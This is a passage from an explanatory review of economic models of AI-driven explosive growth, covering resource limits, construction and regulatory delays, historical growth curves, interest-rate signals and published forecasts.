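Coey's doubts about the research exponents concern both the equations and their inputs. Jones and Tonetti hold λ and β constant, but AI might lower β, as in Agrawal and colleagues' model of search, or raise λ by directing research better. If β fell from 3 to 2, the loop gain in the slow scenario would rise from 0.95 to 1.43 and growth would eventually explode. Starting from 2 percent growth, the explosion would still be more than a century away by the rough formula above. More favorable exponents would therefore change the slow scenario's long-run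 outcome much more than its path over the next few decades.

He would also add "digital workers", AI systems that companies can multiply by investing in them. If they could do every task, they would end the shortage of labour, and the model would become the simple robot economy. If they could do only cognitive work, they would have the same effect as the free cognitive work in the earlier example, and physical tasks would remain the limit.

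Coey's last suggestion is that people often use AI as a partner on a task, so better AI could make workers more productive at the weak links themselves. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines don't help people with their tasks, and people improve at those tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure that the economists chose by judgment. When capital is abundant, output is proportional to what people can do on the tasks left to them, so a tool that doubled their productivity on those tasks would double the output of the whole economy.

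Jones and Tonetti's model may also favour growth by assuming a fixed list of tasks, each of which people have always had to do in some form. They considered letting new goods bring new tasks, but left this for later work because it complicates the model and gives many of the same predictions. They note that, with σ below 1, an additional necessary task could easily reduce output. If automation keeps creating necessary work that only people can do, such as checking AI's results, the share of human tasks would shrink more slowly than the simulations assume.

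## Fixed resources and the time that physical work takes

Even if machines could do every task, they would still need land, energy and ore, and it would still take time to build factories and run experiments. The resource limit depends on how much of each resource exists and how well other inputs can replace it, and the time limit depends on how short each round of building and testing can become.

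### Land in the automated economy

Trammell and Korinek add land to the automated economy and let it stand for any fixed factor, an input whose quantity cannot increase:

Y = A K^(1−n) × land^n

K includes robots as well as ordinary equipment, and n is the share of income that goes to landowners. The equation leaves out human workers because their contribution becomes negligible as robots multiply. Since the amount of land never changes,

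growth of Y = growth of A + (1−n) × growth of K

If people invest a steady share of output, capital eventually grows as fast as output does. Replacing the growth of K with the growth of Y gives

growth of Y = growth of A / n

The Solow model has the same form, with labour as the fixed factor and n equal to two thirds. In the table, A rises by 1.3 percent a year, the rate that produces today's 2 percent growth.

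| Share of income going to the fixed factor | Multiplier (1/n) | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds (workers today) | 1.5 | 2% |
| 20% | 5 | 6.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 13% |
| 5% | 20 | 26% |

In a model without land, steady improvement in machines would make growth accelerate forever. When land is included, growth settles at a constant rate, but that rate is still 13 times today's if land's share is 5 percent.

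Fixed resources also slow growth only gradually. Suppose technology stops improving in the earlier robot economy, which grew by 20 percent a year. With a land share of 5 percent, growth falls to 10 percent only after 73 years, when the stock of machines is 27,000 times larger.

Growth can still accelerate if machines also do the research. The loop gain from the model of automated research is 1/(1−α) × ξ/β, and here 1−α equals n, land's share. With n at 5 percent, ξ at 1 and β at 3, the gain is 6.7, far above the threshold of 1. Land would prevent hyperbolic growth only if its share exceeded ξ/β, or about a third. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) find nearly the same limit in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, where the inputs that people can accumulate need a combined exponent of at least about 0.68. They think the real figure is probably much higher.

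Land makes the outlook for wages worse. As machines multiply on a fixed amount of land, each extra unit of work adds less output, whether a person or a robot does it. If robots are perfect substitutes for people and technology improves only the machines, wages fall. With imperfect substitutes, Trammell and Korinek's condition for rising wages reduces to an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1/n, where n is land's share of income. The threshold is 20 if land earns 5 percent of income, but 2 if it earns half.

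### If nothing can replace the resource

The equation above sets σ between land and everything else at 1, so enough machines can always make up for a shortage of land. If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling. The formula for free tasks in the previous section gives its height, because making machines unlimited is like making all tasks free except the one that the resource performs:

highest output = n^(−σ/(1−σ)) × starting output

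With a resource share of 5 percent, output can rise at most 20-fold if the elasticity of substitution between the resource and other inputs (σ) is 0.5, and 3.6-fold if it is 0.3. If the stock of machines doubled every year, output would reach half of the 20-fold ceiling in a little over four years. As output neared the ceiling, its growth would slow to the rate at which technology reduced the amount of the resource needed per unit of output. If engineers got 2 percent more output from each unit of energy every year, long-run growth would be 2 percent.

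As output approached the ceiling, the owners of the resource would receive a rising share of income. At σ = 0.5, they would receive 10 percent when output had doubled and 50 percent when it had risen tenfold. According to Trammell and Korinek, natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today and the share is not appreciably rising, so they doubt that such a ceiling will matter in the foreseeable future. But the supply of energy and metals has grown along with the economy. The steady share shows that producers have kept up with demand so far, but it is weak evidence of what σ would be if supply stopped growing. Trammell and Korinek choose σ = 1 as a middle case, because they also think it optimistic to assume that resources would not slow growth at all.

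### How much room there is

Trammell and Korinek put energy use at less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu give a thousandth in one passage and a ten-thousandth in another. They also estimate that towns and cities cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which would allow a 67-fold expansion, but only if they replaced every farm and forest.

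Waste heat could become a problem before sunlight runs short. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. If energy use rose a hundredfold and the energy came from fission, fusion or fossil fuels, the heat would reach about 4 watts per square metre, enough to warm the planet roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add much less, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

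Copper is the common metal in tightest supply. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that halving the share of metal in the ore doubles both the rock that miners have to process and the capital they need per tonne of metal. Copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to 0.5 percent today. In an economy ten times larger, miners would be using ore with 0.15 percent copper and would need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne. Below about 0.1 percent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary minerals instead of forming grains of their own, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

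The speed of mining is also a problem. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper in total, and nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling the capital stock in one year, with the same copper content per unit of capital, would require mines to produce 35 times their current output. Binder's main answer is to use aluminium instead, which makes up 8 percent of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to conduct as well, but it weighs half as much.

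The table shows how far output could grow before reaching each limit, if resource use rose in proportion.

| Limit | Growth in output | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap oil | about 4-fold | 2 |
| Copper ore above the 0.1 percent barrier | about 10-fold | 3 |
| Habitable land | 67-fold | 6 |
| Waste heat equal to doubled carbon dioxide | 100-fold | 7 |
| All sunlight reaching the ground | 5,000-fold | 12 |

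Engineers could get past most of these limits by replacing oil with electricity, replacing copper with aluminium, or using less energy per unit of output. But an economy that doubled every year would have to solve these problems one after another within about a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that land and energy leave room for at least a hundredfold increase, enough for explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or less. At 30 percent a year, a hundredfold increase takes 17.5 years. These limits therefore restrict how long very fast growth could last much more than whether it could start.

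Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth has sped up roughly 30-fold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared in that time. From this, they calculate a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth accelerates tenfold. They think the chance that a bottleneck blocks explosive growth is substantially lower than 40 percent, because their model's threshold of 0.68 is probably far below the real figure and because adding AI workers could still produce explosive growth for a time. The 40 percent is only a rough guide because it rests on a single past case.

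### What scarcer oil and ore do to the doubling time

Resources also become more expensive before they run out. Binder recalculates the doubling time assuming that extraction needs more capital to produce the same output. The table shows the doubling times in years implied by his growth rates, for factories running round the clock. At today's extraction costs, the doubling time is 0.9 years.

| Capital needed for extraction | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only | Oil and gas only | All mining and fuels |
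|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 times | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 20 times | 0.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Metals hardly slow growth because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil and gas cause most of the slowdown. Binder writes that people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and that building the capital for an economy four times larger would use up most of the rest.

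Replacing fossil fuels limits the damage. Binder calculates a doubling time of 1.4 years for nuclear power at the costs projected for 2030, and expects one closer to two years than one year at today's costs. With a doubling time of 1.4 years, nuclear power would be the faster choice once oil and gas needed somewhere between five and ten times as much capital as today.

This method works less well for rare materials that have no good substitute. A small industry's costs can rise twentyfold without much effect on an input-output table, but the table cannot show what happens if a material becomes almost unobtainable. One reader of Binder's post calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, but expected manufacturers to use less as the price rose.

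### A minimum length for each round

Time sets a different kind of limit. The hyperbolic curves in earlier sections come from equations in which every improvement feeds back at once, but a better machine has to be designed, built and put to work before it can help with the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time that one round of this feedback takes the generation time.

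His main argument is that each round adds a finite amount, so technology can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds take place before it. The rounds must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to 4 years, so infinitely many fit into that time. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so there is never a singularity.

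The table shows a technology that doubles in every round. Each round takes half as long as the one before, in one case with no minimum length and in the other with a minimum of three months.

| Round | Technology level after it | Length, no minimum | Years elapsed | Length, three-month minimum | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 year | 3 | 1 year | 3 |
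| 4 | 16 | 3 months | 3.75 | 3 months | 3.75 |
| 6 | 64 | 23 days | 3.94 | 3 months | 4.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 34 hours | 3.996 | 3 months | 5.25 |
| 20 | 1 million | 2 minutes | 3.99999 | 3 months | 7.75 |

The two paths are identical for almost four years. Then the path without the minimum reaches infinity, while the path with it settles into exponential growth, doubling every three months. If the gain per round kept rising instead of staying at a doubling, growth would keep accelerating even with the minimum, but the path would still be finite at every date.

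Ord considers it very unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. This undermines the exact dates that continuous equations give, such as the singularity within six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, but growth could still be fast. If a technology doubles each generation, it improves 16-fold a year when the shortest possible generation takes three months, by 100 percent a year when it takes one year, and by 7 percent a year when it takes ten. The speed of growth therefore depends on the shortest generation time, which Ord's mathematics cannot determine.

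Ord describes loops of very different lengths in AI research. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, designing better training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. He expects the fast loops to run out of improvements if the rest of the system stays the same, because each covers only a small part of what makes AI better. If that is right, progress eventually depends on the slower loops, many of which involve physical work.

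### Shortening construction and experiments

Construction delays alone do not slow growth very much in Binder's model. An average delay of two years before buildings produce anything, and six months for equipment, would raise the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. The two-year average allows about four years to construct each building, because builders add materials throughout a project.

As Binder's delay formula showed, better machines raise growth only slightly once delays are long, so faster growth then depends mainly on shortening the delays. Robots could work on a site day and night, but they would still have to wait for concrete to harden, furnace linings to cure and living things to grow, all of which are on Binder's list of physical minimums. A reader of his third post proposed making the machines smaller, since most industrial processes run about five times as fast at a fifth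 of the size. The reader arrived at a doubling time of five weeks, but noted that ovens and electric motors do not follow this scaling rule.

Erdil and Besiroglu use China's growth to judge how fast construction can go. China's economy sustained growth of about 10 percent a year, with a peak of about 15 percent, and explosive growth would be only twice that peak. But China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, and it had a large workforce to move into factories.

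Parallel work shortens experiments when each one can start without the results of the others. A laboratory with 1,000 furnaces can test 1,000 alloys in the time it takes to test one. When the choice of the next experiment depends on the last result, the laboratory can still save time by running every possible next experiment in advance. If each experiment has ten possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment, running all ten alongside the first halves the time but takes 11 experiments instead of two. Fitting three rounds into the time of one takes 111 experiments instead of three, and fitting in four takes 1,111. Each additional round requires about ten times as many experiments, so even a robot workforce that doubled every year would speed up this kind of research only gradually.

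Simulation can replace whole rounds of physical testing where it matches reality. If a project needs ten six-month tests in sequence and a simulator can replace nine, the project takes six months instead of five years. The remaining test still sets a minimum time, as do year-long trials of drugs for diseases that progress slowly.

Output can grow faster than A, even when slow research limits A. Suppose that sequential experiments kept A from growing by more than 2 percent a year. If land earned 5 percent of income, the multiplier of 20 would still allow output to grow by 40 percent a year in the long run, because most of the growth would come from building more machines.

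### Permits and regulation

In his fastest scenario, Binder removes all regulatory time and assumes construction takes only as long as the physical work. A law that postponed automation once, for example by ten years, would delay the whole process without changing its later speed, but requiring a permit for each factory could slow every doubling. The next table uses Binder's simple formula for delays from an earlier section, with r at 0.8 and continuous compounding.

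| Delay between paying for capital and using it | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 59% | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 38% | 1.8 years |
| 5 years | 24% | 2.9 years |
| 10 years | 16% | 4.3 years |

A delay of a little over four years per project would bring growth below the usual 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. Companies could avoid part of this slowdown by applying for permits several years ahead, because they do not have to buy machines and materials until they have a permit. The wait would then tie up little capital, and growth would depend on how many permits officials granted each year. According to the summary of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, yearly doubling is possible "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". That holds only if regulation adds little to the waiting time, since a two-year wait for buildings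 alone raises the doubling time to 1.4 years.

Binder doubts that any country could keep strict rules on robots for long. If one American state restricted robots, investors would build in the next one. If the United States gave up robots and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Even if both countries agreed to give them up, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology.

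Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument. They expect AI regulation to be less like the regulation of nuclear power and more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and has not stopped proliferation. Better software also reduces the computing power needed to train a given AI, so enforcement would require ever closer surveillance. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers out of the country from the 1780s to the 1840s, when the government repealed the bans as futile.

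The example shows that it is hard to keep a valuable technology from rivals. It is weaker evidence on whether governments can restrict a technology at home, which England was not trying to do. Robot factories, mines and power stations are also much easier to find than software. Competition between countries has not removed differences in permitting, and a new factory still takes much longer to build in most Western countries than in China.

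A small country with permissive laws would also need machine tools, chips and robot parts from the few countries that make them, which could refuse to sell. Governments can act quickly. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. It is less clear whether such controls would hold for decades, given how England's ended.

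Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, but they do not rule it out, especially if large and visible AI failures frightened governments into acting together. They concede that there are few precedents, because hardly any past technology could have raised output tenfold.

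## What growth data, interest rates and forecasts show

World output has grown far more than tenfold, but over centuries. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that the growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and only a few hundred more to reach 3 percent. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30 percent a year within decades. But in the richest countries, output per person has grown at a steady rate near 2 percent a year for about 150 years.

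### A curve through 12,000 years

David Roodman fitted one equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE while working at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses the form

growth rate of Y = c Y^B

where c is a constant and B measures how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. His median date for infinite output is 2047.

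Roodman's model includes random shocks such as epidemics, but it still gives a chance of only about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes. The chance is so small because the equation has no resource limits and no way for the link between the economy's size and its growth to break. Roodman accepts that infinite output conflicts with physics, and he takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than it looks.

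The curve also fits recent decades poorly. Without the shocks, an economy growing at rate g reaches infinite output after 1/(B × g) years. To get there by 2047, the world economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 percent a year. Starting from that rate, the same equation reaches infinity around 2069.

An earlier extrapolation of this kind failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of world population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate began to fall within about a decade.

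### Why growth accelerated and then stopped accelerating

The usual explanation, which Michael Kremer tested on population data in 1993, is a feedback loop between people and ideas. More people had more ideas, better technology produced more food, and the food supported more people. Trammell and Korinek point out that this is the model of the automated economy with people in place of machines. If land receives a share n of income and population rises in proportion to output, the ideas equation becomes

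growth of A ∝ A^(λ/n − β)

As with robots on a fixed amount of land, growth is hyperbolic if λ/β exceeds n, land's share of income. The margin was smaller in farming societies than it would be with robots, because landowners received much more than today's 5 percent of income.

Davidson dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. More output no longer produced more people, so growth stopped accelerating. If AI systems could replace people in production and research, more output would again lead to more researchers.

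According to Erdil and Besiroglu, semi-endogenous growth theory explains the later slowdown in growth as well as the early acceleration. World growth slowed as population growth slowed, and the fastest long-run growth so far, about 3 percent a year, is close to the fastest population growth. Roodman thinks steady growth is harder to explain. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet output per person kept growing at a fairly steady rate. In semi-endogenous models, this steady growth comes from a rise in the share of people doing research. That share cannot rise forever, so Davidson considers stagnation this century as plausible as explosive growth.

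### The quality of the early figures

Nobody measured world output in 10,000 BCE, so researchers estimate early output mainly from population, since most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800. The early population figures are also rough. Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled a widely used series, jokingly admitting that they sometimes "pulled numbers out of the sky."

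Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) disputes the view that growth accelerated smoothly as the economy got larger. He tests and rejects the hypothesis that the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1). He also cites radiocarbon studies suggesting that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions. On this reading, growth may have jumped a few times for particular reasons instead of rising steadily with size.

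Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's essay that any B above zero leads to a singularity, so rejecting B = 1 does not rule one out. But he agreed that growth may have come in bursts. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 percent chance of output reaching its actual 1820 level. He also thought the bursts might be over.

Growth has come in bursts before, and another is possible. In a 2000 paper, Hanson modelled growth as a series of exponential phases and projected that the next would have a doubling time of days or weeks, but he had data on only a handful of past phases. There is good evidence that growth rates can change by a factor of ten, but much weaker evidence that size alone causes the change.

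### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked in American data for signs of an approaching singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 percent a year. His tests follow from a model in which information technology improves quickly and σ is above 1. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates some of them monthly. The table shows its ratings for July 2026.

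| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, data to about 2015 | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Yes | One strong and two mild |
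| Statistics miss fast productivity growth | No | Not tracked |

Nordhaus found two signs of a possible singularity and calculated that, by either one, it was a century or more away. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of income. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that rate would reach 80 percent around 2100. But he assumed a constant rate, while in his own model the rise speeds up, so the date could be too late.

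Trammell and Korinek reported in September 2025 that updating the tests did not change Nordhaus's conclusions. They also found little sign of self-replication in the supply chains for robots and computers. Trammell is on the Stanford team, so the tracker is not an independent check on this update.

Stanford dropped the test based on the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear whether a singularity would raise or lower that ratio. In the simple robot economy, output is rK, so the ratio is 1/r. The ratio falls as machines get better at making machines, and Nordhaus would have counted that fall as evidence against a singularity.

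The tracker also measures how close an industry is to self-replicating capital. Suppose a robot sells for $100. Its maker pays $50 for parts, $30 in wages and $20 to the owners of the factory. If the parts suppliers pay 60 percent of their income to workers and 40 percent to owners, capital receives $20 from the maker and $20 from the suppliers, or 40 percent of the price. A share of 100 percent would mean that no human labour went into the robot at any stage. In electronics, capital's share is flat or falling slightly.

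Of the tracker's 12 indicators, two give strong evidence of transformation, four mild and six neutral, and the team sees "no decisive evidence" overall. An indicator counts as strong if it is higher than in 95 percent of simulations in which its earlier trend stopped in 2010, and as mild if it is higher than in 80 percent. Even if every trend had stopped in 2010, chance alone would put two or three of the 12 above the 80 percent line. Capital's share counts as strong because it kept rising along its old trend, so a strong rating does not require acceleration.

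### Productivity growth and industrial robots

American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade, according to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson in Fortune (2026). He thinks earlier investment in AI is starting to raise productivity, but says several more periods of growth are needed to confirm this. Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford lab whose tracker found no break in productivity growth five months later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes gains in narrow tasks but "early and mixed" evidence for the economy as a whole.

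Official statistics may miss some growth, but two estimates of the missing amount are far too small to imply explosive growth. In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz and colleagues at Epoch AI estimate that official figures understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. The AI Index estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. That is about 0.6 percent of GDP, or roughly 0.2 points of growth a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

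In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They found that industrial robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity, or about 5 percent over the 14 years. They found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

The contribution is large given how small a part of the capital stock robots are, so it may include other improvements in the industries that bought them. People also built, installed and programmed these robots. An extra 0.36 percentage points raises the growth rate but does not make growth accelerate, as one would expect from better equipment in an economy that still depends on workers.

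### What interest rates would show

Investors might react before output does. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2025). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. Rearranging the saving rule from the robot economy gives

interest rate = ρ + η × growth of consumption

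where ρ is impatience and η is people's reluctance to postpone consumption. Fear of a catastrophe that kills everyone has the same effect, because saving is pointless for people who expect to die. Low long-term rates would therefore suggest that investors expect neither outcome soon.

The next table shows how strong the signal would be if ρ is 1 percent and η is 1. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year for the first five years, then by either 2 percent or 30 percent a year for the next five.

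| Chance that investors give to the jump | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17% |

If investors were confident of explosive growth within five years, the ten-year interest rate would be unmistakably higher. A 10 percent chance of such growth would add less than a percentage point, and heavy government borrowing could cause a similar rise. A jump in growth more than ten years away would not affect the ten-year rate at all, so longer bonds give a better test of slower scenarios.

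As of July 2026, the Stanford tracker rated ten-year American real rates as mild evidence because they were elevated but not clearly outside their historical range. In September 2025, Trammell and Korinek cited forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who expected artificial general intelligence around 2033. If bond investors agreed with those forecasters and expected explosive growth to follow immediately, ten-year rates would be much higher.

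The argument also depends on savers expecting to share in the growth. People who expect a robot to take their job have a reason to save more, and extra saving pushes interest rates down. Rates would still rise once robots could replicate quickly, because investors would not lend at 3 percent if they could earn 40 percent by investing in machines.

### Published forecasts

Forecasts differ mainly in what they assume AI will be able to do. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) assumes ten years of AI much like today's. Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), a RAND report, compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them. Epoch AI's GATE model links spending on computing to the tasks that AI can do and to the output that pays for more computing. Davidson also describes a 2018 survey of growth experts that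 Nordhaus co-authored.

| Source | Forecast | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey, 2018 | Output per person grows 2.1% a year to 2100 | The future resembles 1900–2000, the period the experts were shown |
| Davidson, 2021 | 30% chance of explosive growth this century | Sufficiently advanced AI arrives |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | About even odds of explosive growth by 2100 | Growth models still hold far outside past experience |
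| Acemoglu, 2024 | AI adds 0.10–0.16 points a year for ten years | AI profitably changes about 5% of tasks |
| GATE, 2025 | AI does nearly all research within several years, and fast growth follows | More computing lets AI do ever more tasks |
| Sytsma, 2025 | Agent World grows 3.8 points a year faster than Tool World to 2045 | AI is safe, and the transition costs little |

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise the technology level, A, by roughly 0.7 percent over ten years. He gets this by multiplying the share of tasks that AI will profitably change, about 5 percent, by an average cost saving of about 15 percent. Output rises a little more than A because investment also increases. Trammell and Korinek note that analyses of this kind focus on production and leave out research.

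The economy in Sytsma's Tool World grows only 0.2 points faster than it would without AI, close to Acemoglu's figure for AI that assists people. The two forecasts provide little evidence about whether AI will remain an assistant, which is the main point in dispute.

In Sytsma's simulations, the economy in Agent World is on average 3.6 times as large as in Tool World by 2045. If Agent World's annual growth were steadily 3.8 percentage points faster, its economy would be only 2.1 times as large, and at the median lead of 2.6 points, only 1.7 times. The average is higher because Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger in some simulations. In about 2 percent of all simulations, Tool World grows faster because AI agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

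Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be for explosive growth. With no improvement in technology and a share s of output saved, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of one AI worker < s^(10/7) × $150,000

They estimate the cost at about $15,000, assuming that software becomes as efficient as the human brain. At that cost, an economy would need to save about 20 percent of its output. This estimate covers only computing. If physical work also required a $30,000 robot for every three workers replaced, the cost would be $25,000 and the required saving rate about 29 percent, which is higher than the rate in most Western countries but lower than the rate in China.

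All the experts in the 2018 survey were at least 90 percent sure that average growth in output per person would stay below 5 percent a year. But they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, and nobody asked them about AI or explosive growth.

The more dramatic forecasts are not fully independent of one another. Most use the ideas equation with exponents based on the work of Bloom and colleagues. Open Philanthropy also employed Roodman and Davidson, supported Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, and helped fund Sytsma's.

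### Why output would move late

Trammell and Korinek write that a take-off led by research would give "minimal advance warning" in the usual economic data. Research is a small part of the economy, and machines that build more machines would also start as a tiny part of it. The table shows an automated sector that begins at 0.1 percent of output and doubles every year at constant prices, while everything else grows by 2 percent a year.

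| Year | Automated share of output | Growth of total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 10% | 12% |
| 9 | 30% | 31% |

For the first three years, the effect would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. Growth would become explosive only four years after it reached 4.8 percent. The effect could be even harder to see in GDP, because prices in the automated sector would fall. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technology could accelerate enormously with little change in measured GDP growth.

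Steady growth today is therefore weak evidence against a take-off that starts in research. It is better evidence against one that starts in factories, because mines, power stations and robot factories take years to build and appear in the statistics as investment.

Other indicators would move earlier. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that capital's share of spending on AI research is already rising at an accelerating rate. The share of research that leading companies say AI does for them would also rise early. In the wider economy, computing's share of business equipment has only returned to its early-2000s level, and electricity generation is growing slightly faster than usual. The clearest early sign of self-replication would be a rise in capital's share of each robot's price, counted along the whole supply chain. This could happen while robots were still far too few to affect GDP.
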